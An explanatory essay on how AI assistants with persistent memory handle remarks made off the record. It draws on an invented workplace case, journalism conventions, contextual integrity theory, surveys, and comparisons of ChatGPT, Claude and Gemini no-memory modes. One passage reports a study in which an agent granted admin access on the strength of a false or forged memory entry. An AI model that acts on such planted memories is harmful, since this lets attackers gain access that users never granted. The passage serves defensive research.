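# How an AI assistant with persistent memory should treat off-the-record conversations

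## What "off the record" means, and how an assistant remembers

An AI assistant has persistent memory when it keeps information after a conversation ends and can use it in later ones. OpenAI gave ChatGPT this feature in April 2024. At first, ChatGPT saved details mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats without the user having to ask. In June 2026, it rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around an improved version of that process, which it describes in *Dreaming*. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, also saves details on its own during a conversation. Its memory is on by default for individual accounts, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

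People sometimes say things "off the record" to an assistant, or in front of one, much as they do with colleagues. They may expect the listener not to keep the remark, not to repeat it, or not to attribute it, and they rarely specify which. A human listener can usually guess or ask. In an assistant that stores sentences for later use, each of these expectations constrains a different part of the system.

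### The Maya case

In this invented example, Maya manages a team. Her assistant joins her calls, remembers across sessions and answers questions in the team's shared channel.

(a) Jonas, who works for Maya, tells her off the record on a one-on-one call that he is in treatment for depression and may resign.

(b) Maya asks the assistant to help her prepare for a talk with the company's lawyer about a complaint against her.

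(c) A week after the call, Maya's boss, Priya, asks in the shared channel who might leave this quarter.

Priya's question is an ordinary one for a boss to ask, and the assistant may hold a stored sentence that answers it.

### What the phrase asks for

Jonas may want no record of the remark. He may be happy for Maya to remember it if she doesn't repeat it to anyone. Or he may not mind Maya planning for a departure, and even warning Priya that somebody might leave, as long as she doesn't name him.

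The *NYU Journalism Handbook for Students* (Penenberg, 2020) defines the four press terms in the table below. The last row gives the rule that Chatham House, a London policy institute, publishes for meetings on sensitive subjects. The right-hand column lists what each term would require of an assistant.

| Term | What the listener may do | What an assistant would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Use the information and name the source | Report it accurately |
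| On background | Use the information without the source's name | Detach the name from the statement before answering |
| Not for attribution | Use the information, identifying the source only by an agreed job or position | Store the agreed description and use no other |
| Off the record | Leave the information out of the story, unless another source confirms it | Keep it out of answers, and know whether the same fact has also arrived by another route |
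| Chatham House Rule | Use the information without revealing the speaker, the speaker's affiliation or any other participant | Protect everyone who attended, including those who said nothing |

These definitions are less settled than a table suggests. Penenberg warns that five journalists will probably give five different ones, and published rules differ too. The Washington Post treats "on background" and "not for attribution" as the same thing. The US State Department's ground rules bar reporters from using anything said off the record in a story, with no exception for facts that someone else confirms. The news agency AP also rules out publication, but the News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* adds to AP's definition that a reporter may use the knowledge to get the facts verified elsewhere. A journalism textbook from Oxford University Press notes that reporters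 sometimes treat such remarks as leads. Speakers use the terms even more loosely. A 1958 Washington Post staff policy, printed in Nieman Reports, already used the term "phony off-the-record" for cases where people said "off the record" but meant only "for background".

None of these rules requires the reporter to forget. The State Department describes off-the-record information as meant for the reporter's education, which assumes that the reporter remembers it. Penenberg tells reporters who agree to such terms to mark their notes so they can later tell what was on the record. The press conventions govern publication and attribution. An assistant that copied them would store Jonas's remark with a label on it, but if Jonas meant "do not keep this", storing the remark at all would violate his request.

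The assistant therefore has to act on each request at a different point. "Do not keep it" has to take effect before anything is stored. The no-memory modes of commercial assistants do this crudely, since they cover a whole conversation at a time. "Do not repeat it" allows storage, but the assistant has to keep the condition attached to the fact and check who is present before mentioning it again. "Do not name me" may be the hardest request to honour in a small group, though it looks like the mildest. Penenberg cautions reporters against including details that would accidentally identify a source. In a team of six, the statement that somebody may leave for health reasons could be such a detail.

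Timing also causes trouble. Under the NYU rules, the two sides must agree on terms before the source speaks, although Penenberg suggests some leeway for people who have little experience of reporters. Hardly anyone on a work call has that experience. Jonas might say something and only then add that it was off the record, when an assistant that saves as it goes may already have saved it. Ethics AdviceLine for Journalists' *What "Off The Record" Means* (2018) relays the reporter Matt Flegenheimer's advice to drop the jargon and ask at the start whether the reporter may name the source, use the information without the name, or at least describe the source's job. An assistant would also need to ask whether it may keep the information at all, which reporters seldom ask.

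### Promises, legal rights and people who agreed to nothing

Confidentiality depends on a promise. If Maya agreed to Jonas's condition, she owes him her silence, but her promise does not bind a court. Penenberg insists that journalists honour their agreements with sources, and also warns that a reporter who refuses to name a source in a legal proceeding could go to jail.

Privileged speech is protected by a legal right to keep certain communications, such as those between client and lawyer, out of evidence. Privilege can therefore hold against a court where a promise cannot. It is also easier to lose, because the law sets conditions for it and disclosure to an outsider can end the protection, which lawyers call waiver. Whether Maya's preparation with her assistant meets those conditions is a legal question that her wish for secrecy and the assistant's discretion don't settle.

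The remaining kind is third-party speech, which covers the words and affairs of people who are not the assistant's users and have usually made no agreement with it. Assistants take in much of this material by design. Anthropic, for example, lists the people in a user's work and life among the things Claude remembers. An assistant can also attach the information to the wrong person. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, Loomba and Leong (2026) give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery to suit a friend who loves sponge cake. A memory system that infers too readily might record that the user is no longer allergic.

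A remark can belong to more than one of these kinds. What Jonas said is a confidence between him and Maya, but for the assistant it is also third-party speech. Maya's notes for the lawyer may be privileged and also contain the account of whoever complained about her.

### How a remark moves through memory

Talking to an assistant does not change its underlying language model. Loomba and Leong distinguish what the model learned in training, the context it has during the current interaction, and what the application saves for future use. Persistent memory is the saved part, often stored in a fairly conventional database. They describe what feels like remembering as "the model being handed its notes again and again".

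Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the cycle into two equations:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

At step t the assistant receives an input x_t. The function R retrieves what is relevant to that input from the stored memory M_t, and the model π combines the input, the retrieved material and its current goals g_t to produce an action a_t, such as an answer. The function U then updates the memory using the input, the action, any feedback o_t and any reward signal r_t. Something said in confidence can be stored only through U and retrieved only through R. Neither function has a separate argument for who is present or the conditions under which someone shared the information, so designers who want the system to take these into account have to include them in the stored entries and the inputs.

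In practice the cycle has six stages. In the first, the conversation enters the assistant's context as typed text or a call transcript. The danger to anything said in confidence is that the system may process "off the record" like any other text, without treating it as a condition.

The next step is writing to memory, when the system saves something for later conversations. It may save a confidence without being asked. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, measured how often ChatGPT does this, using chat histories donated by users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. For each of 7,051 memory updates, they searched the user's preceding message for a command such as "remember this", in several languages and allowing for misspellings. The system made 95.36% of the updates without such a command. A keyword search will miss some indirect requests, and the data, which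 end in February 2026, reflect ChatGPT's older memory system. The newer system depends on requests even less.

The same audit classed 41% of the entries as containing health information, but most of those recorded an age, gender or occupation that the user had mentioned in connection with a health matter. The classifier rated 82% of all entries as posing no privacy risk. Zaman and Hoque give examples more relevant to a case like Jonas's, in which questions about a passing symptom became standing descriptions of the person. Entries can also record states of mind. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) cites one that described a user, by name, as fearing failure over career decisions. Anthropic excludes health and similar sensitive topics from Claude's memory unless the user opts in, so Claude should probably leave out Jonas's depression, but his possible resignation is not obviously excluded.

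The system then merges entries into summaries and profiles. These are derived memories, which the system makes from earlier memories or conversations and words in a way nobody did. Merging can keep a fact but drop the condition under which it was shared. Contextual integrity, a theory that judges privacy by the norms of the setting that information came from, calls such a condition a transmission principle. Several memory designs have no place to store one. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests a prompt, modelled on the memory product Mem0, that instructs the model to write each memory as one concise declarative sentence and leave out where it came from. With that prompt, "Jonas told Maya in confidence that he may resign" would plausibly become "Jonas may resign".

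*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that this kind of extraction turns a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated assertion. In its tests, an agent granted access based on the false statement that "Alice is admin" because the wording was certain, whether the memory named no source, a real one or a forged authority. Ordinary engineering mistakes have a similar effect. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system whose merging step rebuilt each entry's labels from a fixed list and silently dropped every label that was not on it, including one that another team relied on. The developers fixed this with a test that fails whenever a label goes missing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that these losses have to be prevented during merging, because no later stage can recover an entry's source once it has been removed, or its original access limits once they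 have been widened.

When a new task arrives, the system retrieves stored memories, commonly by similarity of meaning, and gives them to the model. Du describes one influential research design that also weighs how recent and how important a memory is. None of those scores depends on who is asking, so a question about departures will match a remark about resigning whether Maya or Priya asks it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) rates the risk of such exposure highest where several users share one memory, and an assistant that serves both Maya's calls and a team channel comes close to that arrangement.

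When the model then answers, it can reveal a confidence without stating it, through a hint, a conspicuous hedge or a recommendation that makes sense only to someone who knows. A private fact could also leave the conversation less visibly, inside a search query. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may use remembered details to phrase its web searches.

A person who deletes something they said in confidence may remove one copy and leave another. OpenAI says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT saved from it, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

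### The human confidant

Maya, by contrast, will forget part of what Jonas told her and the rest will blur, until perhaps she remembers only that he had a difficult spring and trusted her with something. Her sense that it was a secret may well outlast the details. When a memory system merges entries, it can do the opposite, keeping a precise detail but losing any sign that it was secret. Some designers have tried to imitate human forgetting. Du describes a chatbot memory, MemoryBank, in which neglected entries fade along psychology's forgetting curve while frequently used ones grow stronger. That rule is awkward for confidences, because a remark that keeps matching people's questions would be among the last to fade.

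People fail at this too when they gossip or misremember what they promised. Penenberg advises reporters never to rely on memory for off-the-record terms, and a label in a database will stay exactly as it was if engineers protect it. But Maya, unlike a stored sentence, can go back to Jonas and ask what he meant and whether Priya may know. The assistant gets Priya's question a week later in a channel the whole team can read, and asking Jonas there would expose him.

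## Judging whether information fits the setting it is used in

When Priya asks who might leave this quarter, a search by similarity will find Jonas's remark, and the assistant needs a way to judge whether using it would wrong him. Researchers most often apply the theory of contextual integrity to such questions. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a long attack on the theory by law professor Diamantis, describes it as perhaps the dominant academic theory of privacy.

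Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, developed contextual integrity to explain why surveillance can be objectionable even when it collects facts that people have already exposed to somebody, as cameras and shopper cards do. Theories that protect only secret information give few grounds for objecting to it. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that information gathering should suit its setting and that later sharing should follow that setting's norms of distribution. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, notes that it is appropriate for patients to tell a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary. Jonas's remark suited a private talk with his manager, but it is unclear where it may go next.

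In her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, quoted at length on an Internet2 page, Nissenbaum describes privacy as a right to have our expectations about the flow of personal information mostly met, not as secrecy. On this view, the assistant does not wrong Jonas merely by hearing him.

### Five parameters and one confidence

In Nissenbaum's account, a norm about information has five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that leaving any of them out makes the description ambiguous. In her example, a camera removes a transmission principle, reciprocity, because people can see a passer-by looking at them but cannot see who is watching through a camera. The camera's defenders leave this out when they point out that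 any passer-by could see the same people, although they are right that the subjects and the visible facts are unchanged.

The table applies the parameters to Jonas's remark. In the middle column, Maya is alone and asks the assistant to help her plan how to cover his work in case he leaves.

| Parameter | Jonas tells Maya | Maya plans cover in private | Priya asks in the shared channel |
|---|---|---|---|
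| Subject | Jonas | Jonas | Jonas |
| Sender | Jonas | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | Maya | Maya | Priya and the whole team |
| Type of information | His health and his plans | His plans | His plans |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | In confidence (kept) | In confidence (broken) |

Maya's use and Priya's differ only in who receives the information. That difference breaks the transmission principle, because a person who is told something in confidence must not pass it on. The assistant could break the principle even without mentioning the depression.

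Maya's private use is acceptable only if Jonas meant "do not repeat it". Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, drew on interviews with 54 people about fitness trackers to distinguish three conditions that people put on sharing their data: secrecy (the recipient tells nobody), ephemerality (nobody records the information) and anonymity (the information does not identify the subject). These match the three possible meanings of "off the record". One interviewee was comfortable with a doctor knowing something but uncomfortable with "it being in a file". Jonas may feel the same way about the assistant's stored copy.

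The parameters also leave out what Maya does with the information. If she asked the assistant to help her argue against promoting Jonas, every entry in the middle column would stay the same. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for use, which US privacy rules for health and finance often mention. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded. Kumar and colleagues instead treat purpose as part of the context. Either way, an assistant that stores a confidence would need to know the purpose Jonas shared it for and who may hear it.

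### Why a list of sensitive topics is not enough

"Off the record" is a transmission principle because a speaker can attach it to any subject matter. Jonas might say off the record that he dislikes the new office, which no list of sensitive topics would include. He might also tell the whole team that he sees a therapist on Tuesday mornings and would like meetings moved. An assistant that suppressed health information would then fail to do what he wanted. When he confided in Maya, he told her about both his depression and his possible resignation off the record, but a health filter like Anthropic's is aimed only at the depression.

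A filter that checks one sentence at a time can also miss what several sentences reveal together. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person to confess to him was a murderer. Another guest later says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who hears both remarks knows who the murderer is. An assistant could combine Jonas's free Tuesdays with a question he asked about handing over projects and infer much the same secret that he told Maya.

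The topic of a conversation still matters when nobody states a condition for sharing it. Kumar and colleagues contrast a friend who says "Don't tell anyone else—I'm pregnant" with one who describes a miscarriage and assumes that the listener will keep quiet. In the miscarriage case the assistant has no phrase to detect, so the subject matter is some of its best evidence that the friend expects confidentiality. Nissenbaum accepts that designers working in a well-defined setting may sort information into categories, with stricter conditions for mental illness than for most other medical facts. The assistant can therefore use a list of sensitive topics as a cautious default, but it should not use the list to override a condition that somebody stated.

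### Nissenbaum's test for a new practice

The 2010 book sets out a nine-step test for judging a new practice. In the first four steps, the analyst describes the practice as a flow of information, identifies the context, names the subject, sender and recipient, and identifies the transmission principles. In the fifth, the analyst finds the established norms and sees where the practice departs from them. In the sixth, any departure counts as a prima facie violation, meaning that the practice is presumed wrong until someone justifies it. The analyst examines that justification in the seventh and eighth steps and recommends for or against the practice in the ninth.

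By 2019 Nissenbaum described the justification in three layers: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context itself. Suppose a company lets its assistants use everything they have heard to answer senior managers. Priya gets a better forecast and can start hiring early. Jonas may lose good projects because of an illness, which harms him and is probably unfair. Nissenbaum's argument about medicine applies well to the third layer, the purposes of the workplace. She points out that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. Employees who learned that a manager's assistant repeats confidences would stop telling managers that they were struggling, and Priya's forecasts would soon be worse than before.

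The same reasoning can work against the person who confided. Nissenbaum would allow health information to be shared with public health officials against a patient's wishes when that helps contain disease, because this too serves the purposes of health care. An assistant built on her theory could not treat every confidence as absolute.

In 2006 Adam Barth, Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum put the theory into formal logic. In their version, a message is acceptable if at least one of the setting's positive norms permits it and it meets the condition in every negative norm. In a simplified notation, a negative norm for Jonas's remark could be:

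send(assistant, r, m) ∧ contains(m, Jonas, plans) ∧ r ≠ Maya → earlier(agreed(Jonas, r))

The assistant may send Jonas's plans to someone other than Maya only if Jonas has already agreed to that recipient. Many real norms depend on the order of events, so the four used a logic that can express time. Nissenbaum cites a US health rule under which a patient may see psychotherapy notes only with the psychiatrist's prior approval. A program can check the rule about Jonas's plans only if the stored memory still includes his condition. Schneier notes in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* that computer scientists have since used the theory to test and train language models.

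### Control and co-ownership

An older account defines privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves", in the words of the legal philosopher Charles Fried, whom Shmatikov quotes in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. This account is appealing because people who control what others know about them can decide how to present themselves and whom to be close to.

On both accounts, the assistant should keep quiet when Priya asks, but they differ on whether it may store Jonas's remark in the first place. On the control account, Jonas should have a say in that, even if only Maya ever uses the remark. Under contextual integrity, it depends on whether managers ordinarily keep notes of such talks. If the meeting software had displayed a notice that management may read transcripts, and Jonas had clicked to join, someone who treats consent as sufficient would let the assistant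 answer Priya. Nissenbaum would not, because she thinks a flow of information can be inappropriate even when people were notified and could have refused. A defender of control could fairly reply that clicking through a notice gives Jonas very little control.

The communication scholar Sandra Petronio starts from the relationship between the two people. Her theory, communication privacy management, holds that people believe they own their private information, and that anyone they tell becomes a co-owner with responsibilities towards it. The two then have to agree on who else may know and how much. If they never agree, or if one of them breaks the agreement, they experience what Petronio calls boundary turbulence. The University of Minnesota ethics textbook *Chapter 3* introduces her model alongside the question of whether it is okay to reveal other people's secrets.

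Petronio's idea of co-ownership gives Maya a stake in the information, which the control account does not. Suppose she wants to ask someone in human resources, in confidence, how to support an employee with depression. Under the control account, she needs Jonas's permission. Under contextual integrity, she may well not need it if people at that workplace accept such consultations as part of a manager's job. Under Petronio's account, it depends on what Maya and Jonas agreed. They probably didn't agree on anything that specific, so Maya should ask him. An assistant that followed Petronio would suggest this before drafting the message.

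The assistant's own status is less clear. It heard Jonas, but he did not choose to confide in it, and it did not negotiate any terms. Calling it another co-owner would give it a say in his affairs that nobody granted, so it seems better to hold it to whatever Jonas and Maya agreed. English law offers a precedent for protecting the relationship in this way. Richards and Solove, two US legal scholars, contrast the English law of confidence, which enforces expectations of trust within relationships, with American privacy law, which centres on the individual.

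*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) considers whether a machine can be a confidant. It distinguishes weak access, in which a system acquires personal information, from strong access, in which some subject perceives or understands it. If an assistant is capable only of weak access, what it hears from Jonas matters because of what may follow, such as Priya reading its answer. The paper leaves open whether AI agents could have strong access, in which case the listening itself would diminish his privacy. It also notes some early evidence that people tell humanlike systems more than they would tell another person. Such systems can keep what they hear indefinitely, and the companies behind them may be able to read it. Someone who confides in an assistant as if it were a friend may be relying on norms of friendship that do not bind the company.

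### What chatbot users expect

Nissenbaum's test starts from established norms, and few may exist for talking to a machine that remembers. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call an information flow that no norm covers a "lacuna" in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, and they require it to be evaluated in the same way as a flow that breaches a norm.

Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tried to find out what norms exist. They surveyed 300 people in the United States who used ChatGPT. Each rated 30 short scenarios in which the respondent's own ChatGPT conversations went to an outside body, such as a hospital, an insurance company or a government agency. Seven features varied at random:

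- who received the conversations
- the country where the recipient was based
- the purpose of the sharing
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether anyone had informed the user or asked for consent
- whether the data were anonymised
- whether personally identifying details had been removed

On a 100-point scale, the 9,000 ratings averaged 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern.

Only the last three features had a detectable effect on appropriateness, and the effects were small. Collecting data without telling the user lowered the rating by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent. Keeping identifying details lowered it by 2.0 points, and skipping anonymisation by 1.4. Scenarios in which the user was only informed scored about the same as those in which the user was asked for consent, although Tran and colleagues emphasise consent. Even with all three safeguards, the baseline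 scenario reached only about 41, still on the inappropriate side of the scale.

Neither the recipient of the conversations nor the reason for sharing them made a detectable difference. This poses a difficulty for contextual integrity, because Nissenbaum cites two earlier scenario studies she ran with Kirsten Martin as evidence that people attend to all five parameters. The estimates were precise enough that the study would probably have detected a gap of more than about three points between recipients. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing chat data regardless of who receives it. But every recipient in the study was an outsider to the conversation, so the result provides little evidence about the difference between Maya and Priya. Participants also didn't rate the sharing of what a third person had said, which is Jonas's situation.

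Another part of the survey, more relevant to memory, asked respondents what they would let a chatbot use in exchange for more personal answers. On average, they were willing to offer their chatbot history (62.9 out of 100) but not their search history (34.9), the contents of their devices (21.4) or their email (16.6). They also rejected having their chats used to improve their social media feeds. Respondents seem to accept that a chatbot may reuse what they told it, but to resist moving information into or out of that setting, much as Nissenbaum would predict. However, the team added these questions after registering its plan for the study, and surveyed only US residents.

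About 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average, they doubted that their own conversations would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, and about a quarter had used it for mental health support. An assistant should therefore not assume that someone who shares information does not mind where it goes.

### Disagreement and bad norms

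Even where norms exist, people can disagree about which ones apply. Diamantis points out that Nissenbaum compares people using a search engine to researchers in a library, while Google would probably call them consumers and its advertisers would call them something else. Similarly, Jonas would describe his call as a confidence between two people, while Priya could describe it as an employee warning a line manager, who would normally report a staffing risk to her own boss. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply the theory to language models, points out that norms also vary by culture.

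Nissenbaum replies that some of this disagreement comes from vague questions, because people fill in a missing recipient or condition in different ways. According to Kumar and colleagues, she thinks judgments become more alike when surveys ask about specific information flows instead of privacy in general. The ChatGPT survey offers limited support for this. Its scenarios were quite specific, and the ratings still had a standard deviation of about 31 points, though part of that spread must reflect how differently people use a rating scale. Disagreement is less of a problem when the speaker has stated a condition, as Jonas did. Priya's description of the call might be reasonable if he had said nothing about confidentiality.

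A more serious worry is that the established norms may be bad. Diamantis argues that a company practice that survives its first challenges eventually becomes part of the social background, and the theory then offers few tools for removing it. If workplace assistants used information from private calls to answer bosses' questions for several years, employees would come to expect it, and the comparison in Nissenbaum's fifth step would no longer show a departure from the norm. Diamantis also cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis based on norms can overlook the particular concerns of vulnerable people.

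Nissenbaum concedes that critics may find her trust in established norms naive, since some norms persist only because they suit the powerful. She starts by favouring these norms because they may represent a settled compromise between many interests, but she also requires them to be legitimate. Where a practice has no precedent, she says, the analyst can skip the comparison with established norms and evaluate the flow of information directly against interests, values and purposes. Diamantis objects that her list of values includes freedom, efficiency, security and democracy in no order of priority, so a well-funded company could usually defend whatever it wanted to do.

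Diamantis is writing about courts, and acknowledges that rival theories might do worse. The objection is probably stronger for assistants, because the company that sells the product sets its defaults before any dispute arises and has its own interest in what the product remembers. Designers could reduce the problem by having the assistant treat each confidence under the condition that applied when the person spoke. Jonas's remark would then stay confidential even if norms later changed. This works less well when someone confides without stating a condition, because the assistant has to infer one from the norms of the time.

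## What the no-memory modes of commercial assistants do

The no-memory mode is called a temporary chat in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and an incognito chat in Claude.

Memory is usually on by default, so users have to choose these modes. Claude's memory is off by default only for organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, where an account owner can turn it on. Gemini's memory was on by default when it reached British users, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. ChatGPT's memory is also on unless the user has switched it off, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s memory explained*.

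Stored information can also affect the ads a user sees. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the law professor Theodore Christakis (2026) compared the policies and screens of five chatbots as they stood in February 2026. That month, OpenAI began testing ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in the United States. Christakis found that ad personalisation was on by default and, for users with memory on, drew on past chats and stored memories. Something confidential in Maya's stored memories could therefore influence an ad that appears while she is sharing her screen. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

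The table shows how the three no-memory modes worked in late 2026.

| Assistant | Memory on by default | No-memory mode | Can read old memories | Can be switched on midway | How long a copy is kept | Staff may read it | Used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Temporary Chat | Only if the user chooses "Personalized" | No | Up to 30 days | Not ruled out | No, unless the user saves the chat |
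| Claude | Yes for individuals, no for Team and Enterprise | Incognito chat | No, but it reads profile preferences | No | 30 days, or longer under some employers' policies | Not ruled out | No |
| Gemini | Yes at its UK launch | Temporary chat | No | No | 72 hours, or as the employer's archive rules require | Yes, for safety | No |

Gemini's mode has the fewest functions. Users cannot get personalised answers, save information for later, rate a response or use most connected apps, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. Claude's mode does not use memory but still uses the preferences in the user's profile, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. If Maya had described her team in those preferences, Claude would still have that description in an incognito chat.

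Claude also lets users turn memory off for a single chat, which is easy to confuse with incognito mode. Claude then neither uses memory nor adds to it in that chat. But the chat stays in the user's history, and Anthropic notes that Claude can still find it when it searches past chats from another conversation. Something Maya said there could therefore come up later even though it was never saved to memory.

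### OpenAI's change of August 2026

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which announced the memory feature, recommended Temporary Chat for "conversations without memory". OpenAI loosened the mode in two ways on 27 August 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Before the first message, users can now choose to personalise a temporary chat, which lets it draw on existing memories, custom instructions and plugins (connections to other services). They can also turn it into a regular chat later by saving it. Temporary chats are still unpersonalised by default. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026) confirmed this two days after the change and found the new menu even on a free account in Germany.

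An unpersonalised temporary chat turns off both memory retrieval (R in Du's notation) and memory updating (U), while a personalised one turns off only U. If the user has memory on, saving the chat makes everything already said in it available to U.

If Maya leaves the chat unpersonalised and never saves it, she gets close to what a user means by "do not keep it". Nothing she says enters memory, and nothing she said before influences the answers, with one exception for safety. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, limited use of earlier conversations is possible in rare, high-risk situations, even with personalisation off. OpenAI does not specify there whether a temporary chat can itself be used this way later.

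A personalised chat protects what Maya says today equally well, but it can draw on what she said before. If she asks it to draft a hiring plan for Priya, the draft may rely on a stored memory of Jonas's remark, and she may send it without noticing. Someone who assumes the mode ignores stored memories would not expect this. She also cannot change the setting once the conversation has begun.

Saving a temporary chat does the most damage to an off-the-record understanding, because it changes the terms after people have spoken. Jonas might let Maya discuss his situation with ChatGPT on the condition that she uses a temporary chat. She could save that chat a minute later, and Jonas would have no way of knowing. ChatGPT could then use the chat to personalise other conversations, even if she had started it without personalisation.

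Anthropic does not let users convert an incognito chat into a regular one, save it to their history or reopen it after closing it. This is less convenient, because anyone who gets a useful plan has to copy it out before leaving, and the copy then stays in another file. OpenAI's design suits people who decide partway through that they want to keep their work, and its default protects those who ignore the menu. But when the user has promised something to someone else, a mode that nobody can undo is safer.

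### Who still has the conversation

Companies promise that conversations in a no-memory mode won't enter the assistant's memory. Users may think this means that nobody has a copy, but the companies behind all three products keep copies for safety, and Google also cites the need to recover from a system failure. Christakis cites a study by Julia Ive and colleagues in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. That figure is about chatbots in general, so it makes misunderstanding of no-memory modes likely but doesn't measure it.

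All five providers in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to have people read conversations. Google confirms that human reviewers may help with safety even in temporary chats. OpenAI and Anthropic keep copies of these chats for safety purposes, but their instructions for these modes don't specify who may look at them. Christakis says such modes generally leave room for some access to prevent abuse, so users should assume that a person could read what they type.

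Google keeps ordinary Gemini chats that reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects Maya more than Jonas, whose name and illness may be in the text. Anthropic deletes incognito chats on its commercial plans within 30 days, except those it flags as violating its usage policy.

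At work, the employer may also have access to the conversation. If Maya uses an incognito chat on her company's Claude account to prepare for the talk about the complaint against her, nothing enters Claude's memory, but the account's owners can include the chat in a data export. On ChatGPT, eligible Enterprise customers can retrieve temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance interface, even if the company has set a different retention period for other chats.

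Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether work accounts have temporary chats. *Use Gemini Apps* rules them out, while *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App* explains how administrators can allow them. If an employer archives Gemini activity in Google's Vault tool, temporary chats are off by default. If an administrator turns them on, Gemini logs them and keeps them for as long as the employer's rules require. The app does warn users that the activity "might still be visible" to administrators. That warning would be more useful to Maya than a promise about memory, because her employer is the one she would most likely want to keep the chat from.

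Some custom versions of ChatGPT also send data from a conversation to outside services, even in temporary chats. OpenAI cautions that these services may keep the data for longer than 30 days and use it for other purposes.

### Training and the feedback buttons

None of the three companies trains its models on a chat while it remains in a no-memory mode. By contrast, Christakis found that every major provider trains on ordinary consumer conversations by default. This still holds for Gemini, where Google says the setting that permits training is on by default for adults. OpenAI tells personal users how to turn training off, which suggests that it starts on, but by default the company does not train on content from its business plans. Anthropic describes training as something users allow, which would fit either default.

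Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot were not among the five chatbots Christakis covered, but he cites a 2025 study by Jennifer King and colleagues of the privacy policies of six US developers, including Meta and Microsoft. It found that all six train on chats by default.

A user's choice about training can also affect how long a company keeps a conversation. Christakis describes one provider that stores chats for five years instead of 30 days if the user agrees to training. The provider is apparently Anthropic, whose *How long do you store my data?* gives a separate retention rule for users who allow training.

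Someone who has opted out of training can still send a conversation to it by accident. Christakis reports that at least two providers let a single click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button silently override the opt-out for the entire conversation. OpenAI still has this rule and states it in *Data controls in ChatGPT*, but a user rating an answer is probably not thinking of that page. OpenAI does not explain there, or in its instructions for Temporary Chat, whether the rule also applies when someone rates an answer in a temporary chat.

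Feedback to Google can include more of a user's chats. When a user who has turned off the setting that saves activity submits feedback, Google also collects their last 24 hours of chats, and it keeps reviewed material for up to three years. Maya could complain about a bad recipe and also send Google that morning's conversation about Jonas. Gemini's temporary chats avoid the problem because they do not accept feedback.

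Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health. It would exclude training and advertising, keep personalisation separate from other chats, limit retention and human review, and use cryptography so that users depend less on the company's promises. Christakis believes this could work at scale but does not prescribe a design. The difficult part is probably abuse monitoring, which is the reason companies give for keeping copies now. A sealed mode would limit who can keep or see a conversation, as well as keeping it out of memory, but users would still have to know in advance that they needed it.

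### Needs the modes do not meet

All three no-memory modes begin with a new chat, but people often don't know in advance that they will want to say something off the record. Maya may spend twenty minutes planning a project before she has to explain why Jonas might be unavailable. To use a no-memory mode, she would have to open a new chat and repeat the background. If she continues in the same chat, Claude may save the remark while she is still typing her next message.

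Maya could turn memory off for her whole account, but the effect differs between products. Anthropic promises that conversations held while Claude's memory is paused will stay out of memory after the user turns it back on. OpenAI warns that turning ChatGPT's memory back on may create new memories from chats that remain in the history, so turning it off may only delay when a confidence is saved. She could also delete the remark afterwards. A filter that assessed each remark before saving it would suit her better than either product's memory switch.

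On 20 October 2026, OpenAI introduced locked chats in ChatGPT, which work as a partial no-memory mode. A user can hide an existing conversation behind a PIN or the device's own authentication, mainly to keep out someone else who picks up the user's phone. New messages in the locked chat do not personalise regular chats. However, locking does not remove what ChatGPT has already remembered, and if the user later unlocks the chat permanently, all of it may enter regular memory. Locking also does not affect data retention or the use of the chat for training.

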